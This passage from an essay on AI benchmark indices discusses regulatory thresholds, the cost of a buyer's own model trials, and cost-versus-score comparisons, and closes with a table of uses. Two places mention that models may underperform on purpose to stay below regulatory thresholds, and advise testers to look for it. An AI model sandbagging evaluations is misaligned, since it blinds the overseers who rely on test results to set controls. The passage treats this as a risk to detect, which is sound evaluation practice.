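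A threshold is also hard to apply to models close to it. If the threshold were 155 on Epoch's index, Gemini 3 Pro's estimate of 154.0 would fall below it, but the range around that estimate extends to 158.4. The rule has to specify what happens in such cases. It also has to specify which version of the index applies. Otherwise, a model could cross the threshold merely because Epoch had added data about other models.

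Developers would also gain from low scores instead of high ones, much as Argentina's government would have gained from a cheap Big Mac. Testers should therefore check for deliberate underperformance and use the strongest available setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup and 100% in the adapted one, so it would have crossed an 80% threshold only in the adapted setup.

### When a fuller basket is worth the expense

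A combined index is free for someone who only wants to rank models, because Artificial Analysis pays for its own tests and Epoch largely reuses existing scores. Time is a bigger constraint, since a survey as slow as the International Comparison Program would rank models that few people still used by the time it was published.

A buyer that needs a trial on its own work has to pay for it. The firm in Jakarta spends $7 on each attempt at a summary, including the lawyer's time. Suppose it would accept 50% of one model's summaries and 70% of another's, but doesn't know which model is better. An accepted summary would cost $14 on average with the weaker model and $10 with the stronger one. Trying each model on 50 contracts would cost $700 and would nearly always show which is better.

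If the firm thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the published ranking favors the wrong model, the trial saves it $1 per accepted summary on average. The trial is worth its cost if the firm needs more than 700 summaries, so a firm that needs 100 should trust the published ranking and one that needs 10,000 should run the trial. The break-even point is somewhat lower in practice, because the firm can use the good summaries from the trial.

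Publishing the cost beside a score can also keep buyers from overpaying for a small improvement. In the summer of 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 55 on the Intelligence Index and Grok 4.5 scored 54, but by Artificial Analysis's figures, GPT-5.5 cost about three times as much per task ($0.99 versus $0.31).

| Purpose | Is one benchmark enough? | Check it needs | Publish beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking progress over years | No, because models reach its ceiling. Use a joined scale such as Epoch's. | Refit the scale without suspect benchmarks and see whether the trend changes | Benchmarks included, version, date and range of plausible values |
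| Ranking current models | Only if the gap is large and the scores are well below the ceiling. Otherwise use a combined index. | Compare models in the same setup and see whether the order survives other reasonable weights | Setup, effort setting, cost per task, date and margin of error |
| Buying for one workplace | Only for making a shortlist | Try the shortlisted models on the firm's own work, with its own checkers | Share accepted, number of attempts, full cost per accepted result, setup and date |
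| Setting a regulatory threshold | Only as a trigger for closer testing, and only if it measures the specific danger | Use private questions and the strongest setup, and look for deliberate underperformance | Version, setup, testing budget, date, margin of error and the rule for borderline cases |
| Measuring price change | No, because the result depends on the distances between models | Repeat the estimate with different benchmarks and different treatments of error | The full range of estimates, the dates, the type of price used and whether it is per token or per task |
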